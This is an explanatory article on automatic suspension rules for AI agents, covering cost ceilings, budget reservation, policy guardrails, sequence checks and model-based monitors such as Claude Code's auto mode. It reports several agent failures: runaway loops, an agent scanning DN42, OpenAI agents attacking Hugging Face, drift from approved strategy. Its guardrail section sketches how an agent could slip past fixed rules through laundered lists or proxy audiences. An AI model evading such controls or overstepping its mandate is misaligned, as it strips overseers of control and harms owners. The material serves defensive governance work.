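# Automatic suspension rules for AI agents: triggers, termination and the audit that follows

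## What an automatic suspension rule is

An automatic suspension rule is a standing instruction, built into software, that stops an AI agent when a measured quantity crosses a limit. The people responsible for the agent choose the quantity and the limit in advance, so nobody has to notice a problem and debate it while the agent keeps acting. Companies now let agents buy things, edit databases and write to customers, and a suspension rule guards against an agent spending too much, breaking a policy or straying from the job its owners approved. The idea is older than AI agents. US stockbrokers have had to run their automated trading under hard limits since 2011, and one broker's well-documented failure in 2012 shows what can happen when those limits are missing.

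### Agents and harnesses

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology and media regulator, IMDA, instead describes some common features of agents, which plan, decide and act with a degree of independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user has set. In practice, an agent is a language model run in a loop with tools and credentials that let it take actions. The model produces only text, including its requests to use tools. Other software, called the harness, receives each request, runs it or declines to, and returns the result. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) defines the harness as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails that turn a model into a working agent.

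The model can only request an action, so software can inspect the request and refuse it before it takes effect. A place in the system where this can happen is called an enforcement point. The information available to a rule there depends on the tools. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gives the example of a command-line tool, where the harness receives a string of text for every action, and a harmless command has the same form as a disastrous one. A dedicated tool for setting an advertising budget, with a field for the amount, gives the harness a number that it can compare with a limit.

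Telling the model in its instructions to stay under the limit is a much weaker control. IMDA prefers controls that make a forbidden tool impossible to call, and warns that guardrails written into a prompt may be bypassed or "forgotten". TechTarget, a technology publisher, goes further and puts the stop mechanism in a separate control system outside the harness, arguing that an agent that can ignore a stop command will ignore it. TechTarget gives no evidence for this sweeping claim, but the possibility that an agent might ignore the command is enough to justify the design.

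### The advertising agent and three ways to break its terms

Suppose a retailer uses an AI agent to buy its online advertising. The agent may spend up to $2,000 a day and may not use customers' health data. It is approved only to buy search advertisements (paid entries among a search engine's results) for three named products.

Advertisers already use limits like these. At a conference covered in Digiday's *Marketers put up guardrails as AI agents reshape programmatic buying*, a Bayer executive described spending caps on the drug company's buying bots and a step that removes identifying details from data before a campaign can use it. Besides limiting spending, the caps keep the bots from relying too heavily on long-standing data suppliers and crowding out tests of new ones. A media agency executive spoke of the fear that an agent would "blow a quarter's worth of budget in a weekend".

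The invented agent commits a cost violation when it exceeds its cost ceiling, the most it may spend per call, task or period. This would happen, for example, if it had committed $1,950 by mid-afternoon and then placed another $100 of bids. A guardrail violation is a breach of a policy rule that software checks outside the model. If the agent builds an audience out of customers who bought diabetes supplies, it breaks the rule on health data, even if the advertisement costs only $4. A strategy violation is a departure from the authorised strategy, meaning the approved aim, the permitted means and the conditions for using them. If the agent moves $300 into video advertisements because the clicks are cheaper, it departs from the strategy the retailer approved, even though it stays within budget and uses no health data.

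Guardrails and authorised strategies both limit what an agent may do, but a guardrail prohibits particular actions, while a strategy rules out everything it doesn't permit. IMDA classes breaches of either as unauthorised actions, meaning anything outside the agent's permitted scope or authority. The distinction matters because an agent can drift from its strategy without taking any single action that a policy prohibits. One advertiser at the conference, speaking anonymously, complained to Digiday about this kind of drift, saying that a model "will reinterpret your intent over time", though this is one person's impression.

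### The five parts of a rule

Any suspension rule has five parts: a measured quantity, a limit, an action, a person who is notified or has to make a decision, and a condition that lifts the stop. The retailer's daily budget is the simplest case. The quantity is the money the agent has committed since midnight, and the limit is $2,000. If the next purchase would cross the limit, the harness refuses it and halts the agent. The person is the marketing manager. The stop could lift when the manager approves or when a new day starts. If it lifts automatically at midnight, a malfunctioning agent can waste $2,000 every day until somebody investigates.

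For example, OpenAI published a procedure for its own research systems in August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes detectors that read the model's internal activity at every token (roughly, every fragment of a word). They pass suspicious cases to more powerful automated investigators, which review the tool actions, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of activity. The limit is a judgement that a critical security boundary has likely been violated, rather than a number. Crossing it triggers an alert to the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

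So doubt counts against the agent, which is right for a dangerous system. But only the alarm is automatic, and people have to carry out the stop. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting the activity, so if both periods run in full, the activity could continue for an hour after detection. The fifth part is incomplete too. Proof of a false alarm lifts the alert, but OpenAI doesn't give a condition for restarting an activity that the teams have paused.

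The third part, the action, can be mild or severe:

- A **block** refuses one action while the agent keeps running. The harness turns down a $600 bid and the agent tries something else.
- A **throttle** reduces how fast or how much the agent may act, for instance to one new bid an hour.
- A **suspension** stops the whole agent but keeps its state and records, so that it can start again.
- A **termination** permanently withdraws its identity, its credentials and its right to run.

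Amazon Web Services' guidance *AGENTCOST07-BP01 Implement automated cost controls with intelligent cutoffs* explains when to slow an agent and when to stop it. Throttling, which slows the agent, suits sustained heavy use, where the work is legitimate but there is too much of it. If a session has run away, such as when an agent repeats the same reasoning in a loop, a cutoff is more suitable because each turn costs money and throttling would only slow the waste.

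Industry usage is looser than these four terms, and "kill switch" can mean almost any of them. TechTarget distinguishes a soft pause, which holds one thread or queue of transactions, from a hard stop, which cuts the agent's connections and revokes its keys. It also describes circuit breakers, which trip automatically and may stop only the malfunctioning part. A hard stop is still only a suspension if the owners later issue new keys and restart the agent. The speed of a stop is separate from its permanence, and a rule that treats every emergency stop as a termination will make people reluctant to use it.

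### Why the rule is automatic: Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading made up about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. On 1 August 2012, a fault in its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to trading venues, turned 212 customer orders into some 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes. Knight was left with a net long position of about $3.5 billion in some stocks and a net short position of about $3.15 billion in others, and lost over $460 million on these positions. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the US Securities and Exchange Commission's settlement order, gives these facts as the regulator's findings, which Knight neither admitted nor denied.

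The cause was a routine installation mistake. Knight had installed new code on the router's eight servers over several days, but a technician missed one. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, which sent out small orders until a counter showed that the customer's order was full. In 2005 Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting the function. The new code reused the old function's on-switch, so when customers' orders reached the eighth server with the switch on, the old function started up and nothing stopped it once an order was full.

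Before the market opened at 9:30 that morning, an internal system sent 97 e-mails to a group of Knight staff, starting at about 8:01. The e-mails named the router and the error, but nobody acted on them. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Once the market was open, senior staff could see a large position growing in an account with a $2 million limit, but no automated control enforced that limit. The monitoring screen raised no alarms, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. Engineers looked for the fault while the router kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, and those servers began to run the old function as well.

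Of the five parts, Knight had a measurement and a limit. It had no action tied to the limit, no procedure for how staff should respond and no guidance on when to disconnect the system. The router had no automatic shutdown, although the SEC notes that the firm did have automatic shutdowns for certain strategies of one trading group, triggered when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits.

A cap on the firm's total exposure would have cut off the orders whatever had caused them, without waiting for the engineers' diagnosis, which turned out to be wrong. The SEC says a simple double-check of the installation could have prevented the incident, but that check would have caught only installation errors.

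The comparison with AI agents holds only in part. Knight's router was ordinary software repeating one error at enormous speed, while an agent that buys advertisements takes far fewer and more varied actions. But both act faster than anyone can supervise them. IMDA warns that the speed of agents makes it hard to catch unauthorised actions before they do harm, and that people who must continuously approve actions grow tired of alerts and come to trust the system too much. The consultancy Bain observes in a brief on governing agents that no supervisor can review thousands of actions a day.

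### What the Market Access Rule requires

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this kind of accident in November 2010. Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule, applies to brokers with direct access to trading venues. Its text in the Code of Federal Regulations, *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), requires controls reasonably designed to reject any order that would exceed pre-set aggregate credit or capital thresholds for each customer and for the broker itself. The controls must also reject orders that exceed appropriate price or size limits, either individually or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates. The rule contains no figures, so each broker has to work out what is appropriate.

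The aggregate limit is the part most worth copying. Twenty purchases of $150 would each pass a check on single transactions, but together they would put the advertising agent $1,000 over its daily ceiling.

The financial controls must be under the broker's direct and exclusive control, so a customer cannot loosen the limits on its own trading. At least once a year the broker must review whether its controls work, and its chief executive must certify that they comply.

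The Code of Federal Regulations requires blocks in the sense used above, meaning that the broker's system rejects the order and keeps running. The text does not mention halting a whole system. In the Knight case, the SEC relied on the broader duty to maintain reasonable controls and procedures, and criticised the firm for having no procedure to halt the router when it behaved abnormally.

Knight had believed it complied. Before the rule took effect, its compliance department reviewed the firm's controls and found them satisfactory, but it mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned. It did not consider what would happen if the router malfunctioned. In October 2011 a trading desk lost nearly $7.5 million by quoting prices from leftover test data, and Knight corrected that system without checking others for the same weakness. The firm agreed to pay $12 million in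 what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. Neither this rule nor the EU's rules on trading algorithms cover an advertising agent.

### Where the parts exist today

For AI agents, the parts of such a rule are spread across different sources. Cloud guidance is most specific about spending. AWS recommends separate budgets for each cycle of the agent's loop, each task and each day. It also recommends that software outside the agent's control loop check these budgets before every call, rather than send an alert afterwards. OpenAI's procedure is most specific about who is paged and how long they have to respond.

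Government advice is more general. IMDA tells organisations to design ways to take a malfunctioning agent offline, to require human approval before irreversible actions, and to keep a central register of agents' identities so they can remove those they no longer need. In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom released guidance on adopting agents carefully. According to TechTarget, there is still no overarching design standard for stopping an agent.

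No known text combines all three triggers with a co-signed termination (one that takes effect only with a second, independent approval) and an audit, though one may exist, since companies have little reason to publish their internal procedures. Two business texts come fairly close. Sumit Taneja, an executive at the data and AI company EXL, proposes in *Can You Fire an AI Agent?* that every agent have a "resume" recording its scope, prohibited actions, spending caps, shutdown triggers and incident history. He does not say who would have to approve a permanent termination. Bain covers spending caps, forbidden actions and drift from the agent's original mandate, and calls for a tamperproof audit trail that a non-engineer can follow. It also calls for a person to confirm any high-stakes or irreversible step before the agent takes it, but not for a second signature on the organisation's own irreversible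 decision to terminate the agent.

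## Cost ceilings: how a spending limit stops an agent

A cost ceiling is the easiest of the three triggers to automate, because software can compare the agent's spending with the limit without interpreting what the agent is doing. Stopping the agent in time is harder, because it can spend money faster than its owners learn about it. A limit that relies on bills may therefore stop the agent long after it has crossed the ceiling.

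An accounting agent got stuck in a loop and made more than 15,000 API calls (automated requests to an online service) in less than an hour, which cost about $50,000 and disrupted live business transactions. No attacker was involved, according to *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Help Net Security, 2026), which takes the case from a report by Google's security firm Mandiant. *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) adds that the agent was reconciling a financial-services company's ledger when it encountered a corrupted empty value. The tool it used to format the record failed, and the agent kept trying to fix the problem instead of stopping. Churchill, whose company Workloft runs its own agents, relies on the same Mandiant report, so this account doesn't independently confirm the story.

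Similar overruns turn up in public bug reports. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed cases from 21 agent frameworks, which are ready-made software for building agents. In a typical overrun, the agent retries a failed step at a few cents an attempt until the total reaches thousands of dollars. Because Khan went looking for overruns, the collection can't show how common they are, but it does show the same failure recurring in frameworks built by separate teams. Khan also lists 28 cases in which a framework's developers acknowledged a gap in its budget controls, and 14 requests for missing budget features.

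### Reserving the money before the call

A harness can stop an agent before it crosses a ceiling by setting money aside for each call in advance. Khan's software works this way, and so does *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for a system that runs agents with restricted permissions. The cycle has five steps:

1. The harness works out the most that the next call can cost.
2. If that sum fits under the ceiling, the harness reserves it. If not, the harness refuses the call.
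3. The harness runs the call.
4. When the call finishes, the harness records the true cost.
5. The harness releases whatever is left of the reservation.

The condition for letting a call through is:

spent + reserved + maximum cost of the next call ≤ ceiling

Here "spent" means the true cost of finished calls, and "reserved" means the money set aside for calls that are still running.

Suppose the retailer's advertising agent has spent $1,700 of its $2,000 daily limit, and the harness is holding $150 for a pending bid. The agent requests a bid of up to $100 on another advertisement. This would bring the total to $1,950, so the harness allows the bid and now holds $250. The agent then requests another $100 bid, which the harness refuses because the total would be $2,050. A minute later, the first bid wins at $90. The harness records $90 as spent and releases the other $60. The refused bid would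 now fit, since it would bring the total to $1,990.

The maximum cost of a call to a language model takes a little more work to calculate. Providers charge by the token, usually at a higher price for the text the model produces than for the text it receives. The harness can count or estimate the tokens it will send, and it can set a maximum length for the reply. If the price is $5 per million tokens received and $25 per million produced, for example, a request of 40,000 tokens with a reply limit of 4,000 can cost at most 30 cents, 20 for the request and 10 for the reply. If the model replies in 800 tokens, the call costs 22 cents and the harness releases the other 8 cents it reserved.

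Sometimes the harness can't determine what a call cost. The connection may fail after the request has gone out, or the harness may cancel a reply halfway through, and Khan points out that the provider's final usage figure may never arrive after a cancellation. *Agent libOS* releases the whole reservation only if it has confirmation that the call never started. If the outcome is unclear and there is no better measurement, it charges the maximum. This sometimes overstates the agent's spending, but releasing the reservation would let an agent with a bad connection spend money that never counts against its ceiling.

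### Why the maximum has to be a true maximum

The harness admits a call only if the spent and reserved money, including that call's maximum cost, total no more than the ceiling. When the call finishes, the harness subtracts its maximum cost from the reserved total and adds its true cost to the spent total. As long as the true cost is no higher than the maximum, the sum of the two totals falls or stays the same, so it remains within the ceiling however many calls are running.

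If a call costs more than its estimated maximum, the extra cost may push total spending past the ceiling. The harness records each call's actual cost and uses it in the next check, so these errors don't accumulate indefinitely. The final excess can't exceed the combined underestimates for the calls running just after the harness admitted the last one. Running fifty calls in parallel therefore raises the maximum excess from one call's underestimate to the sum of fifty.

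A harness may underestimate the cost of a request by miscounting its tokens. For Anthropic's models, Khan's software multiplies its estimate by a safety margin of 2. This was only just large enough in Khan's tests, where the worst undercount, on complex nested tool descriptions, was by a factor of 1.88. A provider can also change how it divides text into tokens, which makes an old calibration unreliable. If somebody moves the agent to a model that costs twice as much without updating the harness's price list, every maximum the harness calculates will be half what it should be. AWS recommends a cost review before anyone deploys a more expensive model or tool, which would be a natural time to update the list.

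Models that reason at length before they answer are a more serious problem. According to Khan, providers bill for hidden reasoning tokens that the limit on the reply does not cover. If the model in the example produced 20,000 such tokens at the same price, the call would cost 72 cents, but only 30 cents would be reserved. Khan therefore excludes reasoning models from the guarantee and treats reservation as a backup to the provider's own controls on reasoning. This is a large exception because many current agents run on reasoning models. Their owners need either a provider limit that covers all billable tokens or a generous allowance for reasoning in every reservation.

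In tests with other live models, Khan's software stayed within its ceiling in all 382 sessions. Khan wrote the software and ran the tests. The result covers only the usage that providers reported, so an owner still has to compare those reports with the bills.

Cautious estimates also tie up money. Over 5,190 calls, Khan's default estimator reserved on average 6.2 times the true cost, although the median was only 2.5 times. At the average rate, a business that runs 1,000 sessions a day at 50 cents each would have to reserve about $3,000 a day for $500 of real spending. This matters most to a customer who pays in advance. Khan could bring the reservation down to roughly the true cost by counting tokens exactly with a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, but each check then took between about 0.9 and 1.7 seconds. The retailer could easily accept that delay for an agent that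 places a few bids an hour, but it would be a nuisance in a customer chat.

A very low ceiling can also prevent an agent from working at all. Khan tested a ceiling below the estimated maximum cost of a single call. The software did not start in any of the 30 runs, while an unprotected version overspent in all 30.

### Parallel calls and late bills

Many systems check the budget without reserving any of it. *Agent libOS* distinguishes a preliminary check, which can reject a call that won't fit the budget, from a reservation, which holds money for a call that will. Skipping the reservation makes no difference to an agent that makes one call at a time, but parallel calls can each pass the check against the same remaining budget and together far exceed it.

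Suppose the advertising agent has spent $1,900 of its $2,000 ceiling and starts ten helper agents that each try to place a $100 bid at the same moment. Each helper reads the same total, adds $100, gets exactly $2,000 and goes ahead, so the agent ends up at $2,900. In general, if *n* parallel calls pass the check on the same total and each costs *m*, the excess can reach (*n* − 1) × *m*. A cruder check, which tests only whether the agent has already reached its ceiling and ignores the cost of the next call, lets the excess approach *n* × *m*. With that check, an agent at $1,999 would end the round at $2,999.

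Khan reproduced this fault in Python, a common programming language for agents. When parallel helpers shared a budget without a lock, they overspent in all 30 runs. With a lock, which lets only one helper at a time read and change the total, they never overspent. Khan found the same pattern in 11 of the catalogued cases. Khan's own software is written in Rust, whose compiler rejects a program that tries to copy a budget or reuse it after handing it to a helper. For a single agent, a four-line Python counter worked just as well. The advantage of the Rust version is that a programmer can't forget the lock.

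Late information causes a different kind of excess. If an agent spends at a rate *r* and the spending figures are *d* minutes old, the agent will have spent another *r* × *d* by the time the figures reach the ceiling. The ledger agent's $50,000 in an hour comes to about $833 a minute, and the true rate was somewhat higher because the loop took less than an hour. With figures ten minutes old, the agent would have overshot by about $8,300, whether the ceiling was $100 or $10,000.

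The formula also shows how recent the figures must be. To hold the ledger agent's excess to $100, the harness would have needed figures no more than about seven seconds old, about the time the agent took to make 30 calls. AWS's *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization* sets a goal of detecting cost spikes within minutes, rather than days later in billing data. That would have been a great improvement for the ledger agent's owners, but a five-minute delay would still have cost them more than $4,000.

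A slower agent leaves its operator more time to stop it. On 9 May 2026, an agent whose operator had given it access to an AWS account asked to join DN42, a network where hobbyists practise running internet infrastructure, so that it could index the network. Lan Tian (2026) recounts in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* that the operator shut the agent down after 24 hours and was left with an AWS bill of $6,531.30. Members of the network may have added to the bill, since Lan Tian has sections on wasting the agent's AWS traffic and on trying traps for language models against it. Logan Kelly, writing for the software vendor Waxell, quotes the operator's reason for stopping the agent: "the cost too high and much charges on card". Kelly also cautions that the story rests on Lan Tian's account and the operator's statements, which outsiders can't readily check.

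If the whole bill built up over those 24 hours, the agent was spending about $4.50 a minute. If the spending figures were ten minutes old, the agent would have gone only about $45 over a ceiling before an alert was sent, so an ordinary alert could have limited the loss if the operator had acted on it quickly. If the figures were a day old, the alert would have arrived too late to prevent any of the spending.

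When spending figures arrive late, a cap on the spending rate, *r*, limits how much an agent can spend before the figures show it. If the harness limits an agent to $5 a minute and the figures are at most ten minutes old, the agent's owners can set the stop $50 below the real ceiling and stay within it.

### Ceilings within ceilings, and limits on steps and time

One ceiling is rarely enough. AWS recommends several budgets, including one per cycle to catch a single runaway loop, one per task to catch too much total work on one request, and one per day to catch sustained high use. A company with several agents also needs a ceiling for the whole organisation.

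Suppose the retailer allows its advertising agent 50 cents for each model call, $4 for each task and $20 a day, with a limit of $500 a day for all its agents together. These limits cover the model's work and are separate from the $2,000 for advertisements. If the agent gets stuck in a loop of 30-cent calls, each call is within the first limit, but the harness refuses the fourteenth because it would bring the task to $4.20. If the agent starts a new task each time this happens, the daily limit stops it after 66 calls in total. The $500 limit applies only if more than 25 agents use up their daily allowance.

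The harness must charge each call to every ceiling above it. *Agent libOS* does this by passing each charge from the process that incurs it to the process that started it, and so on to the top. Otherwise, an agent could multiply its budget by starting helpers. Ten helpers with $4 each could spend $40 on a task for which the retailer had approved $4.

A rate limit, which caps the number of calls a minute, can't replace these ceilings. A loop that makes 20 calls a minute at 30 cents each stays within a limit of 20 but costs $8,640 a day. Churchill suggests that a rate limit could have stopped the ledger agent at about its two-hundredth call. That is plausible because the agent averaged at least 250 calls a minute, but the limit would have had to halt the agent rather than make it wait. A similar loop at 150 calls a minute would have stayed within a limit of 200 and still cost about $500 a minute.

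Calls can also grow more expensive while their number stays the same. An agent usually sends the model its earlier work with every new call, and AWS notes that the owner pays for every token of this history again each time. If each step adds 2,000 tokens, then 100 steps send about 10 million tokens and 200 steps send about 40 million. At the $5 price used above, the shorter run costs about $50 and the longer one about $200, before any discount for repeated text, so doubling the number of steps quadruples the cost.

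AWS recommends separate limits on an agent's steps, its tool calls and how fast its history grows. A tool call can incur two charges, one for the outside service and one for the tokens the model needs to read the result. A step limit is crude because it stops productive agents as well as those going in circles. But it needs no price list or billing data, so it still works when the cost estimate is wrong. A time limit has the same advantage, and it also stops an agent that a step limit would miss because it makes few calls but leaves rented servers running.

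### Alerts and enforced limits at the providers

Providers offer both alerts, which tell someone that spending is high, and enforced limits, which block the next call. The two are easy to confuse when a settings page labels both as budgets.

AWS uses a five-level scale to rate how well an organisation controls agent costs. A company at the lowest level learns of overruns from its monthly bill. At the second level, it has account-wide budgets with basic alerts, and limits on a few of its most expensive agents. Software doesn't enforce limits for each cycle, task and day until the third level. Companies at that level also have alarms that go off when a measurement such as token use moves two or three standard deviations from normal. These alarms can reveal a problem long before the agent reaches its ceiling, but they don't cap spending, and they need a reliable baseline, which a new agent doesn't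 yet have.

AWS puts enforcement at a gateway between the agent and its tools, where written policies determine which requests may pass. An attacker who manipulates the model's instructions can't change those policies. In the same guidance, AWS uses a different product to keep the agent on permitted topics, which may save tokens but doesn't limit spending.

Khan describes controls on individual calls for OpenAI and Anthropic. Developers can set a maximum number of tokens for an OpenAI completion and a budget for extended thinking in Anthropic's model. These settings help the harness work out the maximum cost of the next call, but they don't limit total spending, since an agent can make any number of calls. Before relying on a provider's account-wide limit as well, an owner should find out whether it blocks calls or only triggers an e-mail, and how out of date its spending figures may be.

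A limit on the provider's side matters because some spending never passes through the harness. Criminals steal the keys that companies use to pay for AI models and resell the access. Help Net Security's *Stolen AI access leaves companies with cloud bills* (2026) reports that one thief made more than 500,000 calls in under eight hours and left the victim with nearly $1 million in charges. That is about $2,000 a minute, more than twice the ledger agent's rate. Even a perfect ceiling in the victim's harness would have missed these calls, because the thief could use the key to call the model directly. One group tested stolen keys with requests too small to set off the victim's security alerts.

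The retailer should therefore give each agent its own key and, where the provider allows it, put an enforced limit on that key. A prepaid balance can serve the same purpose. Khan mentions a payment company, ATXP, that rejects an agent's requests once the agent's wallet is empty. Khan considers this a late defence because the agent has already sent the request by then. Still, a wallet that can't go below zero limits the loss even if the harness fails completely.

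### The cost of stopping halfway

A hard stop can waste money. If the advertising agent has used $3.90 of its $4 allowance on a market analysis and needs another 30 cents to finish, stopping it saves 30 cents but may leave the retailer without a finished analysis for the $3.90 already spent. An owner who often sees this happen will raise the ceiling until it no longer stops anything.

AWS's answer is graduated throttling, in which the harness slows the agent as it approaches its limit. Suppose the agent has used $16 of its daily $20 by noon. The harness could spread the remaining $4 over the next twelve hours, which allows about one 30-cent call an hour. The most urgent work can continue, and the marketing manager has time to see what is happening and decide whether to allow more spending.

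Throttling works well for a daily ceiling because the allowance resets the next day. It helps less with a ceiling on a single task. Slowing the market analysis does not make it cheaper, so if it needs $4.20 it will still hit the limit, only later. The harness also needs a hard stop as a backup to the throttle, to end runaway loops.

For a single task, keeping the agent's work is more useful than discarding it. If the manager approves another 30 cents, a suspended agent can resume the analysis where it stopped. The harness could also pause the agent at $3.50 and keep the last 50 cents for saving its results and describing what remains to be done. Stopping in the middle of a payment or a database change raises other problems, which are part of carrying out a suspension.

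The $3.90 is spent whether or not the agent continues, so the manager only has to decide whether the finished analysis is worth another 30 cents. That may be easy if the task is well understood. But an agent stuck in a loop can also appear to be one attempt away from success, as the ledger agent presumably did thousands of times. This is a good reason to have a person approve the extension instead of the agent.

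### Computing costs and the money an agent spends

The $2,000 for advertisements and the $20 for the model's work need separate ceilings. With a single ceiling of $2,020, an agent stuck in a loop could spend all of it on model calls without buying one advertisement, and the harness would detect no violation until the money was gone. A ceiling on computing alone would not protect the advertising money, because the agent can commit hundreds of dollars with one 30-cent call.

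When an agent bids for advertising, it states the most it will pay, but the harness has to estimate the cost of a model call. Model providers usually report token use with the reply, while an advertising platform may take longer to report what it has charged. Until it does, the harness should keep the full bid in reserve.

Rented servers are easy to overlook when setting a spending limit. Lan Tian describes the DN42 agent's AWS infrastructure, and the $6,531.30 bill came from AWS, so a limit on the agent's model calls might not have caught the server charges. A server has no fixed total price when the agent starts it, but the harness can create a maximum by reserving the hourly price for a set number of hours and shutting the server down when they run out. It would have to reserve money for data traffic separately and cap that traffic too.

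An agent can keep working after the harness refuses a purchase. If it has no advertising money left, it may use its computing allowance to look for a bid that will fit. One refused bid doesn't justify stopping the agent, because a smaller bid may be sensible. The harness should suspend the agent after several refusals in a row, or once the remaining money is too little for any useful bid.

Neither ceiling measures every kind of harm. *Agent libOS* treats a budget as a limit on how much permitted work may run, and leaves what is permitted to other controls. Churchill reports that the ledger agent could write directly to the company's billing databases. A $100 ceiling would have prevented almost all of the $50,000 bill, but the agent could have damaged billing records with its first few calls.

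## Governance guardrails: turning a policy into a trigger

A guardrail would have been the right control for protecting the billing records from the ledger agent. But companies write most policies for people, in sentences such as "do not use customers' health data in marketing", and a program can't apply these until somebody turns them into tests on the agent's requests. This can take only a few lines of code, but some policies can't be turned into such a test.

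### From a written policy to a check

At the enforcement point, the harness gives the rule the name of the tool, the arguments of the call and anything else the rule needs, such as the agent's recent actions. The result is to allow the action, block it, ask a human or suspend the agent. The retailer could write its ban on health data like this:

```
rule:        no_health_data
tools:       create_audience, upload_customer_list
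suspend if:  3 different blocked attempts within 24 hours,
             or any attempt to change a label or this rule
block if:    any source column has the label "health"
ask if:      any source column has no label
otherwise:   allow
notify:      marketing manager
```

Suppose the agent calls the audience tool with two columns, "customer number" and "diabetes orders". The retailer's data catalogue labels "diabetes orders" as health data, so the harness refuses the call and returns the reason to the model. The model can then request an audience built from other data. If "diabetes orders" were a new column that nobody had labelled, the harness would hold the call and refer it to the marketing manager.

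Anyone writing a ban should think just as carefully about what happens when information is missing. *From Craft to Kernel* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Arbiter-K, software that checks an agent's requests before they take effect. In the paper's example, a command reads a computer's password file and sends it to an outside website. Arbiter-K turns the command into a record with a type (read, write or execute) and ratings for confidentiality and trustworthiness, each low, high or unknown. The sample rule blocks the command because it combines high confidentiality with low trustworthiness, but the rule allows every other combination, so an action with an unknown rating goes through. That may be tolerable for a web search, but a rule on payments or personal data should treat "unknown" as a reason to stop and ask.

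A company can write its rules in ordinary code or in a format designed for policies. *Tether* (2026), which presents a policy engine for monitoring agents, shows one example policy in the formats of the systems OpenShell, Cedar and Dogwood.

### Fixed rules and what they miss

The health-data rule is fixed and checks typed values, meaning fields that hold a known kind of content, such as an amount, a date or a label. The same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer, and an auditor can see why. Each rule adds only milliseconds of delay, according to *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the field.

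Blocking an action can help an agent finish its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) tested small fixed checks on a call's arguments and the state of the database, using a benchmark that scores the final state of the data. The checks could raise the number of completed tasks, because some of the blocked actions would have silently corrupted the data and made the task impossible to complete.

However, a fixed rule covers only the routes its author thought of. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) gives the example of a rule against sending messages after reading a file. That rule works only if its definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, some of which may be buried deep in the system. Similarly, the advertising agent might copy the customer numbers from the diabetes orders into a plain list and upload it. The list has no health column, so the agent's rule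 would allow the upload.

Arbiter-K closes this gap with taint tracking, which attaches a warning label to sensitive or untrusted data and to everything made from it. The plain list would carry the label of the orders it came from, and the harness would block its upload until a human or a fixed check cleared it. Wen and colleagues also label everything the model produces, which can create a lot of extra checking.

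Labels don't help if the agent never touches the sensitive data. It could target customers who buy sugar-free sweets and foot cream, and reach many of the same people. Someone who understood the policy's purpose would object, but nothing in the call matches the rule.

### Rules judged by a model or a person

A second model can make this kind of judgement. It reads the written policy and the proposed action, then decides whether the action breaks the policy. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, has an "auto mode" that works this way. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* presents it as a remedy for approval fatigue, in which users stop paying attention to what they approve. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) quotes documentation saying that a separate model reviews the conversation before each action. It blocks actions that go beyond the task, target unfamiliar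 infrastructure or appear to follow hostile instructions the agent has come across. gu-log (2026), a technology blog, counts more than 20 default block rules, including ones against weakening security and bypassing review. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the model judges the script's contents, which a fixed rule on the command's name would miss.

A model may also answer the same question differently on different days, and a cleverly worded request can mislead it. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* notes that checks by language models lack formal soundness, so nobody can prove that an action that passes them is safe. They are also slower than simple pattern checks. Wen and colleagues rank the options from pattern checks, which take microseconds, through small and large models to human approval, which takes minutes or hours.

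It therefore makes sense to run the fixed rules first and send only the unclear cases to a model. Claude Code applies users' permission rules before a classifier model judges the actions. Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) propose a similar division in *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, though their example doesn't quite follow it. Their e-mail agent has a structured rule with fields for who must approve, how and when. The "when" field is set to "after email is generated", and a language model reads the activity log to decide whether that has happened. The log already records the event, so a fixed check would have used less compute and been more reliable.

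Asking a person takes the most time and effort of any option, and people are not reliable at catching dangerous actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents. The 3% may only reflect that most requests are harmless. But in a comparison by Anthropic, as reported by the website Hyrax, testers caught only 143 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands (13.6%), while the classifier caught 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The retailer should save the "ask" result for a few decisions, and show the marketing manager a whole campaign plan instead of every bid.

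### Rules about the order of actions

Some policies concern a sequence of actions, each of which is harmless alone. *MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), which describes a framework developed at the bank Barclays, gives the example of an agent that does market research, consults a client, assesses the risk and places a trade. The agent is allowed to take each step, but if the bank requires independent approval between the analysis and the trade, the sequence breaks the policy.

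MI9 checks such rules with finite-state machines. A finite-state machine is a small program that is always in one of a fixed number of states and moves between them when certain events occur. The MI9 example is a bank transfer that needs a manager's approval within 60 seconds:

1. The machine starts in an idle state.
2. When the agent calls the transfer tool, the machine moves to "pending approval" and the time starts to run.
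3. If an approval arrives from someone in a manager's role within 60 seconds, the machine moves to an accepting state.
4. If the 60 seconds run out, the machine can report a violation, and the framework decides how to contain the agent.

The machine stores only its current state and the deadline, so it needs little memory however long the agent has been running. Wang and colleagues usually limit a pattern to fewer than ten events, partly so that people can still audit it. The retailer could use the same machine for new campaigns over $500, giving the manager ten minutes to reply.

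A rule like this protects the money only if the harness holds the transfer while it waits for approval. If the harness carries out the transfer at step 2, it will detect the missing approval a minute after the money has gone. MI9 has a separate safeguard that requires approval before use, and anyone who copies the example should include that safeguard too.

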